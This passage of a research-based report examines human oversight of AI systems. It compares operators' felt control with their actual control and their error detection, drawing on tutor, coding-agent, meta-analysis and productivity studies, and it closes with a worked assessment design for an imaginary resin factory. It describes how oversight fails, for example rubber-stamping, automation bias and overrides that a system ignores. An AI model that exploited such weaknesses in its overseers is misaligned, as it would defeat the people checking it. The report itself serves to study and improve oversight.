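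That study did ask respondents directly about causes. Almost two thirds (64.8%) often or always had to solve problems independently, and half of them agreed that digital or automated work was the reason. Respondents can be wrong about causes, but a plant could still usefully ask the same question, because if operators report less freedom than last year, it helps to know whether they attribute the change to the AI system or to something else, such as a new shift manager.

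*When flexibility feels like control* measures "digital autonomy", meaning employees' control over decisions and methods in digital work. The measure explicitly excludes control over the technology, although its label could suggest otherwise.

### What workers say in interviews

Interviewers can ask people which decisions they have lost and whether they mind. *How Digital Technologies Modify The Work Characteristics* (Fréour, Pohl and Battistelli, 2021) reports interviews with experts, managers and users in an organisation that had begun to introduce drones and robotic process automation (software that carries out routine computer work). Employees had not lost autonomy when the technology took over repetitive tasks that nobody found motivating. In their review, Niehaus and colleagues go further, reporting that employees felt more autonomous because they had more time for valuable work.

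The interviews and the German survey need not contradict each other. Software can free an employee for other work by doing a dull task for her, or it can take a decision from her by telling her what to do next. A single AI system can do both. A scheduler might save a planner three hours of typing but set the order of work for everyone on the floor, so the findings may depend on whether the researcher interviews the planner or the workers on the floor. Fréour and colleagues studied only one organisation, and its managers and experts may have had reasons to speak well of the project.

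Before a system arrives, people tend to expect a loss of autonomy. Walczok and Bipp (2023), in *Investigating the effect of intelligent assistance systems on motivational work characteristics*, summarise two interview studies with this result. In one, with 24 employees and managers from six Dutch logistics organisations, warehouse workers feared that robots would restrict their autonomy. In the other, 76 German experts from science, politics and industry saw the same risk in smart watches and data glasses.

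Walczok and Bipp also cite interviews by Baethge-Kinsky in which production workers who already used assistance systems described much the same monotony and routine as without them, unless their employer had also enlarged their jobs. An assembly worker who has always followed a fixed sequence may lose little control when a projector displays it. A worker who had developed her own order of steps over the years would lose more if the system allowed only the official one.

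### Five characteristics of good oversight work

Overseeing an AI system can be a bad job. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues held four workshops, each with three people who had experience of marking student work in psychology or computer science. An AI system had graded 82 answers, and the participants had 20 minutes to check the grades, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most started by marking everything again. They soon found this inefficient, and some felt useless, bored or frustrated. They then designed paper versions of a better interface.

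Faas and colleagues organised the results using SMART, a model of good work by Sharon Parker and Caroline Knight. Its name comes from five characteristics:

- Stimulating work calls on a variety of skills and feels meaningful. Checking obviously correct grades did neither. Participants preferred ambiguous answers and students who were just below the pass mark, because an error by the AI could make those students fail.
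- Mastery means that overseers understand the AI system and their own role, and find out how well they are doing. Participants wanted to know how certain the AI was about its grades and what their corrections changed.
- Autonomous work lets people decide when and how to do it. An overseer might choose which cases to check, put a difficult one aside, or decide whether to correct an error herself or have the AI try again.
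- Relational work connects people with colleagues and with those whom the work affects. One group designed a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with other markers.
- Tolerable work has a manageable load and doesn't pull people between conflicting roles, such as marking the tests and overseeing the system that marks them.

Mastery in this sense is broader than self-efficacy, because an operator can be confident of spotting errors without knowing what happens after she reports them. Autonomy is close to job control, so it doesn't guarantee control over the AI system.

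The characteristics can also conflict. Some participants were tempted to go back to marking when they had a button for changing a grade, so they left direct corrections out of their designs, giving up some control to make their role as overseers clearer. That may be sensible for exam grades, which can wait while the AI tries again, but removing the manual override in a chemical plant for the same reason would be reckless.

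A study of twelve people in short workshops cannot show that these five characteristics improve oversight. Faas and colleagues took the categories from existing theory and describe their advice as points for designers to consider. The study left open which characteristics would cause trouble in a real job.

### Three months of overseeing an AI assistant

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The tutors, seven men and one woman, were advanced students in computing subjects who taught weekly classes and marked exercises. They also had to oversee an AI learning assistant that 159 students used to work through exercises in a chat window. Each tutor read at least five anonymised conversations a week and wrote feedback on how the assistant should have behaved.

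One researcher sat in on the tutors' twelve weekly meetings and took notes without joining in. After six and twelve weeks, the tutors discussed the oversight task in one-hour workshops. They also answered four questionnaires, the first before they knew about the task. None of the researchers belonged to the team that ran the course, which should have made it easier for the tutors to complain.

The tutors complained that the task was repetitive, and one called it "like a chore". They were most troubled that they couldn't tell whether their feedback had any effect. One said that they "don't know whether it helps". Another felt the task was time-consuming "for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students.

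In week 9, the researchers changed the interface so that tutors could filter and save conversations, share them with one another, message students and receive comments on their own feedback. They also used the tutors' feedback to rewrite the assistant's standing instructions, mainly so that it would explain less of the context and give hints that revealed less of the answer.

The table gives a questionnaire statement for each characteristic, with "oversight task" in place of the original placeholder, and summarises what the tutors reported.

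| Characteristic | Sample statement | What the tutors reported |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | "The oversight task requires a variety of skills" | Repetitive throughout; the filter helped |
| Mastery | "I have clear planned goals and objectives for my oversight task" | Goal and impact unclear; higher ratings after the changes |
| Autonomous | "The oversight task allows me to make a lot of decisions on my own" | High ratings and few complaints |
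| Relational | "I have the chance in my oversight task to get to know others" | Much lower than for tutoring; sharing with peers welcome |
| Tolerable | "I am under constant pressure at my oversight task" (reverse-scored) | Manageable, but ratings fell somewhat |

The tutors felt autonomous because they could choose which conversations to read and how to judge them. They valued the filter because it gave them more choice, though some still wanted the option of a quick thumbs up or down. All three autonomy statements in the questionnaire concern freedom in doing the task, not influence over the assistant, so a tutor with no such influence could still score high.

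For most of the study, the tutors had no actual control over the assistant. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of their feedback before letting it affect students, and the researchers used it only once, in week 9. The tutors' doubts about their control were therefore reasonable, and an interface that reassured them before then would have misled them. Their felt and actual control were both low, even though their autonomy scores looked healthy.

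At least one tutor noticed that the assistant had changed after one update, but at the second workshop all eight still said the impact of their work was unclear. One said that the impact was "not always so visible". Some messaged students as a more direct way to intervene, and one of them wrote messages that were really corrections for the AI. Faas and colleagues conclude that better screens cannot make up for a missing connection between what overseers do and how the system behaves.

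Between the workshops, ratings of mastery rose for seven tutors and stayed the same for one. However, two of the three mastery statements are about receiving information or feedback on one's performance, and the researchers had just given the tutors an inbox for that purpose. The ratings could therefore rise without any tutor becoming better at finding the assistant's mistakes or more confident in doing so.

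The relational ratings moved the other way. Tutors said that sharing conversations created "a sense of community", yet seven of the eight rated the task as equally or less relational afterwards. Faas and colleagues suspect that having some contact made the tutors notice how little they had. If so, a survey score can fall even when an improvement has worked. With only eight tutors, the result may also be due to chance.

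The tutors also did not agree on what the assistant should do. One realised they had treated the same behaviour as a problem in one chat and "as the opposite" in another. Tutors asked for common guidance, partly for fairness. Faas and colleagues argue that someone with the authority to do so had to decide how the assistant should behave, because information from an interface could not settle the question.

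The study has no comparison group, and the tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, at the end of a semester, when their other work was also increasing. The study therefore cannot show how much each change contributed. Nobody counted how many of the assistant's errors the tutors found or missed, so the results describe the tutors' experience of overseeing the assistant, not how well they did it. The long observation is still valuable because a one-hour trial might have shown that the tutors had plenty of freedom without revealing how much their doubts about the task mattered to them.

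### From tutors to operators

The university tutors read chat logs when it suited them, and a mistake might leave a student with a poor hint. They had no running machine to stop, no night shifts and no risk of injury. Faas and colleagues expect their findings to apply best to similar jobs and don't claim that they hold for oversight in general.

The nearest equivalent in a plant is reviewing an AI system's work afterwards. An operator might go through last night's set-point changes, or a sample of the parts that a camera system rejected, and mark the ones she disagrees with. If her comments go to an engineer or a supplier and she never hears about them again, she is in the tutors' position. She would probably also come to doubt the point of the task. The remedy would be to act on some of her comments, tell her which ones, and explain why the others were rejected.

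An operator supervising a live process from a control room can often see the level respond when she overrides a valve, so she has better evidence of her influence than the tutors had, at least when the process is fast enough. But she can't leave an alarm for later. Faas and colleagues expect less freedom over timing in such work, so control-room operators may not rate their autonomy as highly as the tutors did. They may well be bored too, because live monitoring tends to be uneventful, whereas reviewing logs is repetitive.

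People in a plant could easily disagree about goals as well. Product specifications settle some questions, but not how close to its limits a column should run, or how much wear on a pump is acceptable for a little more output. If the day shift keeps correcting the AI in one direction and the night shift in the other, a manager has to choose a standard.

Several tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant's answers, which made a dull task more rewarding. But Faas and colleagues warn that overseers who learn their standards from the system they oversee may become less able to judge it independently. The risk would be greater for a trainee operator who has only ever seen a column under AI control. She may come to regard whatever the AI does with the valves as normal, and would then have little reason to object when it does something wrong.

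## Does perceived control go with effective oversight?

Nobody counted the mistakes that the statistics course tutors caught, and most studies of felt control have the same gap. To find out whether operators who feel in control also oversee an AI system well, researchers need to measure oversight independently of how the operators feel.

### Three grades of effectiveness

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways for an overseer to reduce harm. The least demanding is handover, in which the overseer takes over when the AI system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. A simulator test can score handover by how long the operator takes and the state of the process afterwards. The operator has to know what is going on in the plant, but doesn't have to discover the failure if an alarm signals it.

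Error detection is harder because the AI system may keep running without any sign of a fault. The overseer has to identify a bad output and decide whether to override it. Her success depends partly on how easy the errors are to detect and how well the available interventions work. An operator who spots every bad set-point but can only report it to an engineer the next morning would prevent little harm.

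The most demanding grade is synergy, in which the person and the AI system together perform better than either would alone. The overseer has to override wrong outputs and leave right ones alone, so this grade also counts the harm that overseers do by overriding right ones. To score it, a researcher has to know how well the person and the AI system each perform alone, and few plants would have both figures.

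*Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany (edited by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), lists further measures, including how closely overseers follow the oversight protocol and how performance changes over the long term. Adherence to a protocol is easy to audit, but an operator can complete every step and still miss the error.

### Hits, false alarms and the override rate

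Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task. Signal detection theory measures an overseer's sensitivity (d′), which is how well she tells wrong outputs from right ones, separately from her response criterion (c), which is how readily she intervenes in general. Both are calculated from her hit rate, the share of wrong outputs she overrides, and her false alarm rate, the share of right outputs she overrides.

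d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.80) is 0.84. A d′ of 0 means the overseer is guessing. A higher c means she is more reluctant to intervene.

Suppose two operators each review the same 200 AI outputs, 20 of which are wrong, and then rate how much control they felt.

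| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden | 16 of 20 (80%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Right outputs overridden | 18 of 180 (10%) | 9 of 180 (5%) |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 | 0 + 1.64 = 1.64 |
| Response criterion (c) | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| Override rate | 34 of 200 (17%) | 19 of 200 (9.5%) |
| Felt control (1–7) | 4 | 6 |

A is more sensitive and readier to intervene, while B misses half of the errors but reports more control. B may feel more in control because the session seemed to go more smoothly with fewer problems noticed.

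The override rate would mislead a manager in the same direction. B's rate of 9.5% is almost the same as the AI system's true error rate of 10%, which could make it look as if B caught nearly every error and A kept interfering. A third operator who overrode 34 outputs at random would have the same override rate as A but would catch only three or four errors. The rate also depends on how accurate the AI system is. If the system made only 5 errors in 200 outputs, A, with the same skill, would override 23 or 24 outputs instead of 34, and only about 4 of those overrides would be justified, compared with 16 before.

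Which overseer is better depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does, as well as on sensitivity. Suppose every false alarm turns a correct output into a faulty one. A then leaves 22 faulty outputs (4 missed and 18 spoiled) and B leaves 19, while the AI system alone would have left 20, so by a simple count A makes things worse. But if a missed error does ten times as much damage as a false alarm, the total damage is 58 units with A, 109 with B and 200 with no overseer. A is the better overseer whenever a missed error does more than one and a half times as much damage as a false alarm, as it surely does if the error could overheat a reactor.

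The comparison is also imprecise, because only 20 of the 200 outputs were wrong. The difference in d′ between A and B is 0.48, with a standard error of about 0.47, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Automation bias and calibration

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for information and thinking it through. Sterz and colleagues expect it particularly where systems are highly reliable. It can make people more reluctant to override the machine, which raises the criterion, and lead them to gather less evidence, which lowers sensitivity.

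*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which seeing a model's score did not make people's decisions more accurate and, under some conditions, made them more racially disparate, because people anchored on the score. It also cites work from 2020 in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI system showed them a wrong answer. The book says that having a person approve every decision is the strongest form of control, but that it turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions. An operator who clicks "approve" 300 times in a shift takes part in every decision and may well feel in control of them all. Drawing on a taxonomy by Baum and Laux, Faas and colleagues argue that this kind of routine approval provides no oversight.

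Overseers can also intervene too much. Sterz and colleagues note that people who are overconfident in their abilities override accurate or fair outputs. Gaube and colleagues cite an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), whose title attributes poor reliance on AI to "an illusion of human competence". A high self-efficacy score could therefore come from an operator who corrects the AI system well or one who keeps overruling good advice.

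Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches her performance. An operator who is 90% sure of each of 50 decisions is well calibrated if 45 are right, and overconfident by 30 percentage points if only 30 are. But in the example of A and B, 90% of the 200 AI outputs were right, so an operator who approved them all without looking and said she was 90% sure of each would be perfectly calibrated and would catch none of the errors. Her confidence is useful as a warning only if it is also lower for the outputs that turn out to be wrong.

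### Programmers who missed silent defects

Few researchers have asked people to rate their own oversight and also checked which errors they caught. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues did both in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each participant completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code by itself. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect that the checks missed. For example, one program for members' bills ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

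The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read, edit and test the code, and they submitted it once it had passed the checks and they were satisfied. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the solution met all the requirements and how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions.

They fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%).

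| Average for silent-defect tasks | Defect fixed | Defect not fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, first three tasks | 4.30 | 4.12 |
| Confidence, last three tasks | 4.22 | 3.94 |
| Thoroughness | 4.14 | 3.49 |
| Time on the task (minutes) | 10.8 | 5.8 |

Participants' confidence barely differed between good and bad solutions, so it gave almost no warning of defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how well their first three solutions had worked. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, but their average confidence hardly changed (4.17 before and 4.09 after). Because a five-point rating is not a probability, these figures can't show exactly how overconfident participants were.

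Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, correlating at 0.27 with whether participants caught the defect. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. But participants with higher ratings did not reliably spend more time or run the code more often than those with lower ratings. If the same holds for operators, a supervisor might learn something from a drop in one operator's rating below her usual level, but not from ranking operators by their ratings.

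Even that may be too generous, because participants rated themselves after the task, and someone who has just found a hidden defect has good evidence that she was thorough. The difference in time has a similar problem, since people who found the defect also needed time to repair it.

Participants' ratings of their own Python skills, which come closer to self-efficacy, did predict success. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57% (rank correlation 0.34, p = 0.041). Only six people called themselves beginners and seven advanced, so the percentages are rough. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Dissanayake and colleagues also report that the less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident in their solutions.

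Participants mostly failed because they ran the wrong checks, not because they did nothing. They went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, but they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in only 35, and they misread it in five of those. They could have caught the billing error, for instance, by testing a charge together with an equal refund, which should have left a balance of zero. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily have exposed it. The number of clicks or tests an overseer makes would therefore be a poor measure of the quality of her oversight. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch also did not distinguish caught defects from missed ones.

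Success with the agent may also have made people less careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues rightly call the result suggestive.

Nobody asked the participants how much control they felt. They had a great deal of actual control, since they could change every line of the code, but they lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, because they didn't know that anything was wrong. The experiment therefore shows that oversight can be poor even when operators have nearly complete control. It probably doesn't show how often operators would miss errors in a plant, because the tasks were short, one participant said they felt low-stakes, and the share of silent defects that participants fixed ranged from 8% to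 75% depending on the task.

### A correlation in the opposite direction

In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), people shared control of a movement with a robot in five different proportions. Higher ratings of agency tended to go with longer, less efficient paths, with a correlation of 0.52 across 120 data points.

The likely reason is that less assistance both increased the feeling of agency and made the path longer. In the moving-dot experiment by Wen and colleagues, hidden assistance improved performance and raised ratings of control. Felt control can therefore correlate positively or negatively with performance, depending on what the assistance does and whether people notice it. Even with the robot, the trade-off was only partial, since stronger assistance sometimes gave a nearly optimal path while agency ratings stayed above the midpoint of the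 five-point scale.

An efficient path shows how well the person and the robot moved together, but good oversight depends on whether the person would have stopped the robot if it had headed for the wrong place.

### Do people improve on the AI system?

There is much more evidence on synergy, although it doesn't cover feelings of control. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference in standard deviations, using Hedges' g. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

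In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's suggestion, as an overseer does when approving or overriding an output. The combination outperformed both people alone and the AI system alone when people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI system alone when the AI system was better (g = −0.54).

One set of experiments that they describe used the same AI accuracy for different tasks.

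| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI system. If so, operators would be least able to tell when to overrule an AI system where it does better than they do, which is also where companies are most likely to install one. This is still a hypothesis, and the experiments didn't set out to test it.

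Oversight can still reduce risk when the average is negative, because most of the performance measures treat one error much like another, as the simple count of faulty outputs does in the example of A and B. An overseer who spoils several good outputs but prevents one explosion would worsen the average while making the plant safer. The test is also strict, because researchers compare against the better of two measured averages, and the higher one is more likely to have benefited from luck.

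The follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI. AI agents searched the literature, selected the papers and extracted the data, and they are to repeat this as new papers appear. The first published run used 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI system alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). That interval overlaps with the earlier one, so there is no good evidence that synergy has become harder to achieve.

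In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor a division of labour made a significant difference. But in the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI when it provided explanations (p = 0.002), and synergy was greater when people and AI did different parts of the work (p = 0.031). Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory. They also checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so the agents may have made unnoticed errors.

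Neither analysis examines whether people who felt more in control or more confident performed better. The newer one excludes papers that measured only people's experience of working with the AI system, which is reasonable for its purpose but leaves out much of the research on felt control.

### Felt and measured speed in software development

People can also misjudge how much an AI system helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced software developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools.

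Beforehand, the developers expected AI to shorten the work by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had shortened it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI.

These people were experts at their own work and had reported how long each task took. But they did each task only once, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. An operator who oversees an AI controller has the same difficulty. She sees what the column did after she intervened, but not what it would have done if she had left it alone.

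The 19% figure describes tools from early 2025 and is out of date. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported a new experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for developers from the first trial (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for newly recruited ones (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these estimates unreliable because some developers declined to take part rather than work without AI, and 30 to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by then, but the update doesn't compare measured speed with perceived speed.

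Self-reports have remained very favourable. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026) (349 respondents, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly), technical workers typically reported that AI made them three times as fast but increased the value of their work less, by 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Nobody timed the respondents, so their estimates could be right.

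The 2025 trial therefore shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether an AI system helps or hinders them, though it doesn't show that they still make this mistake. The trial measured speed, not control, and a developer who overestimates her speed may still be good at finding errors in the AI system's code.

### The missing study of operators

Industrial studies that measure both operators' perceived control and how well they catch an AI system's errors seem to be missing, or at least hard to find. Salgado-Criado's *Human oversight of artificial intelligence* takes an operations perspective, but it covers how managers define and organise oversight, not how well operators do it.

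Two experiments in simulated workplaces come fairly close to testing whether perceived control goes with effective oversight. In one, older workers assembled a product with a cobot and rated their control, but the researchers counted the workers' errors, not the cobot's. In the other, set in a simulated formaldehyde plant, the researchers didn't ask participants how much control they felt.

A single plant would probably have too few operators to test whether felt control goes with effective oversight. With 12 operators, a correlation between felt control and d′ would have to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant. An 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 would require about 85 operators, and more if each reviewed only a few wrong outputs, because the individual d′ scores would then be imprecise.

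### Felt control as a support for oversight

Some researchers think that overseers who feel in control will do the job better. An operator who believes that nothing she does will matter has little reason to keep monitoring the system, and may develop the helplessness that Ly and colleagues warn about. Feeling in control may also make people take responsibility. Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions, although they mean actual responsibility, not the feeling of it.

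Faas and colleagues' workshops on marking give this view some qualitative support. One participant, who set out to prevent students from failing because of an AI error, had a better experience than the others in the group. But the group also linked its negative feelings to being answerable for possible errors, because its members thought a person, not the AI, should be responsible for a grade. Nobody measured whether the participants who felt responsible caught more errors.

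To support this position, an experiment would have to raise operators' felt control while keeping their actual control, their information and the AI system's errors the same, and then show that they oversee the system better. Signal detection analysis would test this more precisely than counting interventions. Sensitivity (d′) should rise if felt control makes people more vigilant, whereas if it only makes them bolder, the criterion should fall while d′ stays the same.

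Overriding more readily could still be worthwhile. If B had A's criterion of 0.22 but kept her own sensitivity, she would catch 14 or 15 of the 20 errors instead of 10, but would also override about 27 correct outputs instead of 9. Those extra overrides might be acceptable at a chemical plant but not on a packing line that loses money at every stop.

### Felt control as a mask

The opposing view is that a feeling of control can hide the fact that overseers are powerless. An employer who sees high ratings of perceived control may conclude that oversight works and stop checking whether the override works. The operators may not complain either, because they see no problem. Gaube and colleagues warn that people may then blame the overseers for the designers' or the organisation's failures.

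In the moving-dot experiment, people felt more in control when the computer was ignoring many of their commands, which supports part of this argument. The silent defects support a related but different claim, since those programmers had plenty of power and were confident because they didn't know about an error.

The rest of the argument needs evidence that overseers with a false feeling of control check less, or call for help later, than overseers who know that their control is limited, and that this leads to more harm. An operator who knows that her override is useless may simply give up, in which case the illusion would do no harm except to remove the chance that she would complain.

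The two positions are compatible, because a feeling of control might make an operator more attentive when her override works and delay her call for help when it doesn't. A simulator experiment could test both by giving some operators an override that works and others one that the system ignores. Half of each group would see a light that confirms every button press. If the first position is right, the light should raise d′ among operators whose override works. If the second is right, operators whose override is ignored should take longer to phone for help if they have the light.

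## Designing an assessment for a workplace

An employer can check how oversight works in one plant without waiting for such an experiment. Suppose a resin factory introduces an AI system that recommends process settings, such as the feed rate and cooling of its reactors. The factory's 40 operators work in four crews of ten and rotate through day and night shifts. The operator on duty can accept a recommendation, reject it or enter a different value. The factory and its results are imaginary, but the calculations would work the same way for a real one.

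### Choosing the measures

SafeTeam's *Human-Machine Collaboration in Operations and Performance Monitoring* (2025), from a European project on digital assistants in aviation, sets out a procedure for people without expertise in human factors. They first write down who uses the system, in what conditions, how people and the system interact, what it should achieve and what could go wrong. They choose measures only after that, starting from the effects they hope for or fear. At the resin factory, the description should include how many reactors one operator watches at night, because an operator who can easily check a recommendation at noon may have only five seconds to check it at 3 a.m.

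A good measure changes when the thing it measures changes (SafeTeam calls this sensitivity) and doesn't change when something else does (selectivity). For measures used outside the laboratory, SafeTeam gives particular weight to whether they interrupt the work, whether non-specialists can use them and whether operators accept them. Time estimation and bodily signals do badly on these criteria, so the factory leaves them out.

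SafeTeam's own suggestions for measuring agency and controllability don't suit the factory either. One seven-item questionnaire also covers enjoyment, satisfaction and the system's accuracy. Another asks how much freedom to decide the *AI system* seems to have, so an operator who feels powerless could still give a high score. A single question asks who produced a joint outcome, on a scale from 1 (definitely the artificial partner) to 9 (definitely me). It is quick to answer, but SafeTeam warns that it doesn't work for monitoring tasks.

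The factory therefore settles on this set:

| Question | Measure | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Felt control | Four questions about changing process settings, answered from 1 to 7 | Operators, after a shift |
| Job control | The four COPSOQ items on influence at work | Operators, after a shift |
| Self-efficacy | Confidence from 0 to 100 in three tasks of increasing difficulty | Operators, before a simulator session |
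| Workload | The six NASA-TLX ratings, reported separately | Operators, after a shift |
| Actual control | Intervention tests | Engineers |
| Error detection | Sensitivity (d′) and response criterion with seeded errors | Simulator |

The questions on perceived control have to make sense before the AI system is installed, or there will be no baseline. "When you thought a setting was wrong on this shift, how far could you change it?" works both before and after installation. The self-efficacy questions might ask operators how confident they are that they can restart a reactor after a routine stop, run it by hand during an upset, and spot a plausible but wrong setting.

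### Testing actual control

Engineers can test actual control without assessing any operators. During a planned stop, when a wrong value can do no harm, an engineer rejects one recommendation, replaces another with her own value and reverses a third she has already accepted. Each time, she checks the valve as well as the screen and notes the delay. She then waits to see whether the change lasts, because the AI system might resend the rejected value a minute later. She should use an ordinary operator's login, since her own account may have rights that operators lack.

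A command that reaches the valve may still come too late. Suppose an operator accepts a feed rate that is far too high, and the reactor will reach its safety limit 25 minutes later. The rise in temperature becomes visible after 6 minutes. Entering a correction takes 1 minute, and the temperature keeps rising for another 12 minutes after that. The time left for noticing the problem and deciding what to do is:

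25 − 6 − 1 − 12 = 6 minutes

Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, cite a guideline for industrial alarms that allows six high-priority alarms an hour, or 10 minutes for each. They also cite the pilots who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009 after birds had disabled its engines. Those pilots took 2 minutes to decide, which Johnsen and Park consider an exceptional minimum. Neither figure is a measured limit for this task, because the first comes from a general guideline and the second from one very experienced crew in a well-designed cockpit. But an operator with 6 minutes has less time than the guideline allows, so the factory shouldn't rely on her as its only protection. It could warn her earlier or restrict how far one recommendation can change the feed rate. If the restriction delayed the limit to 35 minutes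 and nothing else changed, she would have 16 minutes.

The engineers can check this estimate in the simulator by scripting the correction, so that no operator's skill affects the result. They run the fault from 20 different starting conditions and might find:

| Correction entered | Runs that stayed below the safety limit |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes after the wrong setting | 20 of 20 |
| 12 minutes after | 17 of 20 |
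| 16 minutes after | 3 of 20 |
| Never | 0 of 20 |

A correction at 12 minutes raises the chance of a safe outcome by 85 percentage points, but the same correction at 16 minutes raises it by only 15. The simulator has to respond as the reactor does, so the engineers should first check that it reproduces a few upsets from the factory's records.

### Baseline, staggered start and seeded errors

The factory draws lots to decide which two crews start first.

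| Time | Crews A and B | Crews C and D |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 4 weeks before the start | Questionnaires | Questionnaires |
| 2 weeks before | Training, first simulator session | Training, first simulator session |
| Week 0 | Start using the AI system | Continue without it |
| Week 12 | Questionnaires, second simulator session | Questionnaires, second simulator session |
| Week 13 | Continue | Start using the AI system |
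| Week 25, and again after a year | Questionnaires, simulator session | Questionnaires, simulator session |

Until week 13, crews C and D are the comparison group. If a new production manager makes everyone feel less in control, C and D's ratings should fall too. The comparison isn't perfect, because C and D take over reactors that A and B have been running with the AI system's advice, and crews talk at handover.

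All crews should answer at the same points in their rotation, for example after the second day shift and the second night shift. Johnsen and Park cite evidence that accidents are more likely at night. Comparing one crew's day ratings with another's night ratings would mix the effects of AI with those of tiredness.

In each simulator session, operators review 100 recommendations alongside the readings and trends they would normally see. Twenty of the recommendations are wrong: some are obviously out of range, some rely on readings from a drifting sensor, and some would be right for a different grade of resin. Two process engineers agree beforehand on which are wrong and how dangerous it would be to follow each one. The operators know that there will be errors but not how many. Each session needs new cases of similar difficulty, or operators will recognise the old ones.

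Nobody should seed errors in live production. An operator might accept one, and crews who found out about the practice might mistake a real error for a test.

Simulator results will probably be too favourable. The real system might be wrong once in 500 recommendations, and people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. Operators also know they are being tested, which SafeTeam warns can improve their performance and motivation. A few full-length scenarios should therefore supplement the 100 short cases. They can show whether operators notice a developing fault, and whether they do so within the 6 minutes available.

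### What 40 operators can show

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). The standard error depends on how much operators' scores vary. Suppose felt control has a standard deviation of 1 point and answers on two occasions correlate at 0.74, as they did on one part of the Sense of Agency Scale. The standard deviation of the change is then:

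√(2 × (1 − 0.74)) ≈ 0.72 points

With 20 operators using the AI system and 20 still waiting, the smallest difference in change that the factory can reliably detect is:

2.8 × 0.72 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.64 points

Averaging two baseline questionnaires makes the starting point more precise and lowers this to 0.55.

| Design | Smallest detectable difference (1–7 scale) |
|---|---|
| 20 against 20, no baseline | 0.89 |
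| 20 against 20, one baseline | 0.64 |
| 20 against 20, two baselines | 0.55 |
| The same, allowing for similarity within crews | 0.67 |
| All 40 before and after, two baselines, no comparison group | 0.28 |

The last design looks the most powerful, but it can't separate the effect of the AI system from anything else that happened in those months. The design in the row above is the most realistic. Members of a crew share a supervisor and a rota, so their answers tend to change together. If the changes correlate at 0.05 within crews, the detectable difference grows by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.05) ≈ 1.2, to about 0.67. If a quarter of the operators also don't answer, it rises to about 0.77. Both figures are optimistic, because two crews in each group are too few to show reliably how much crews differ regardless of the AI system.

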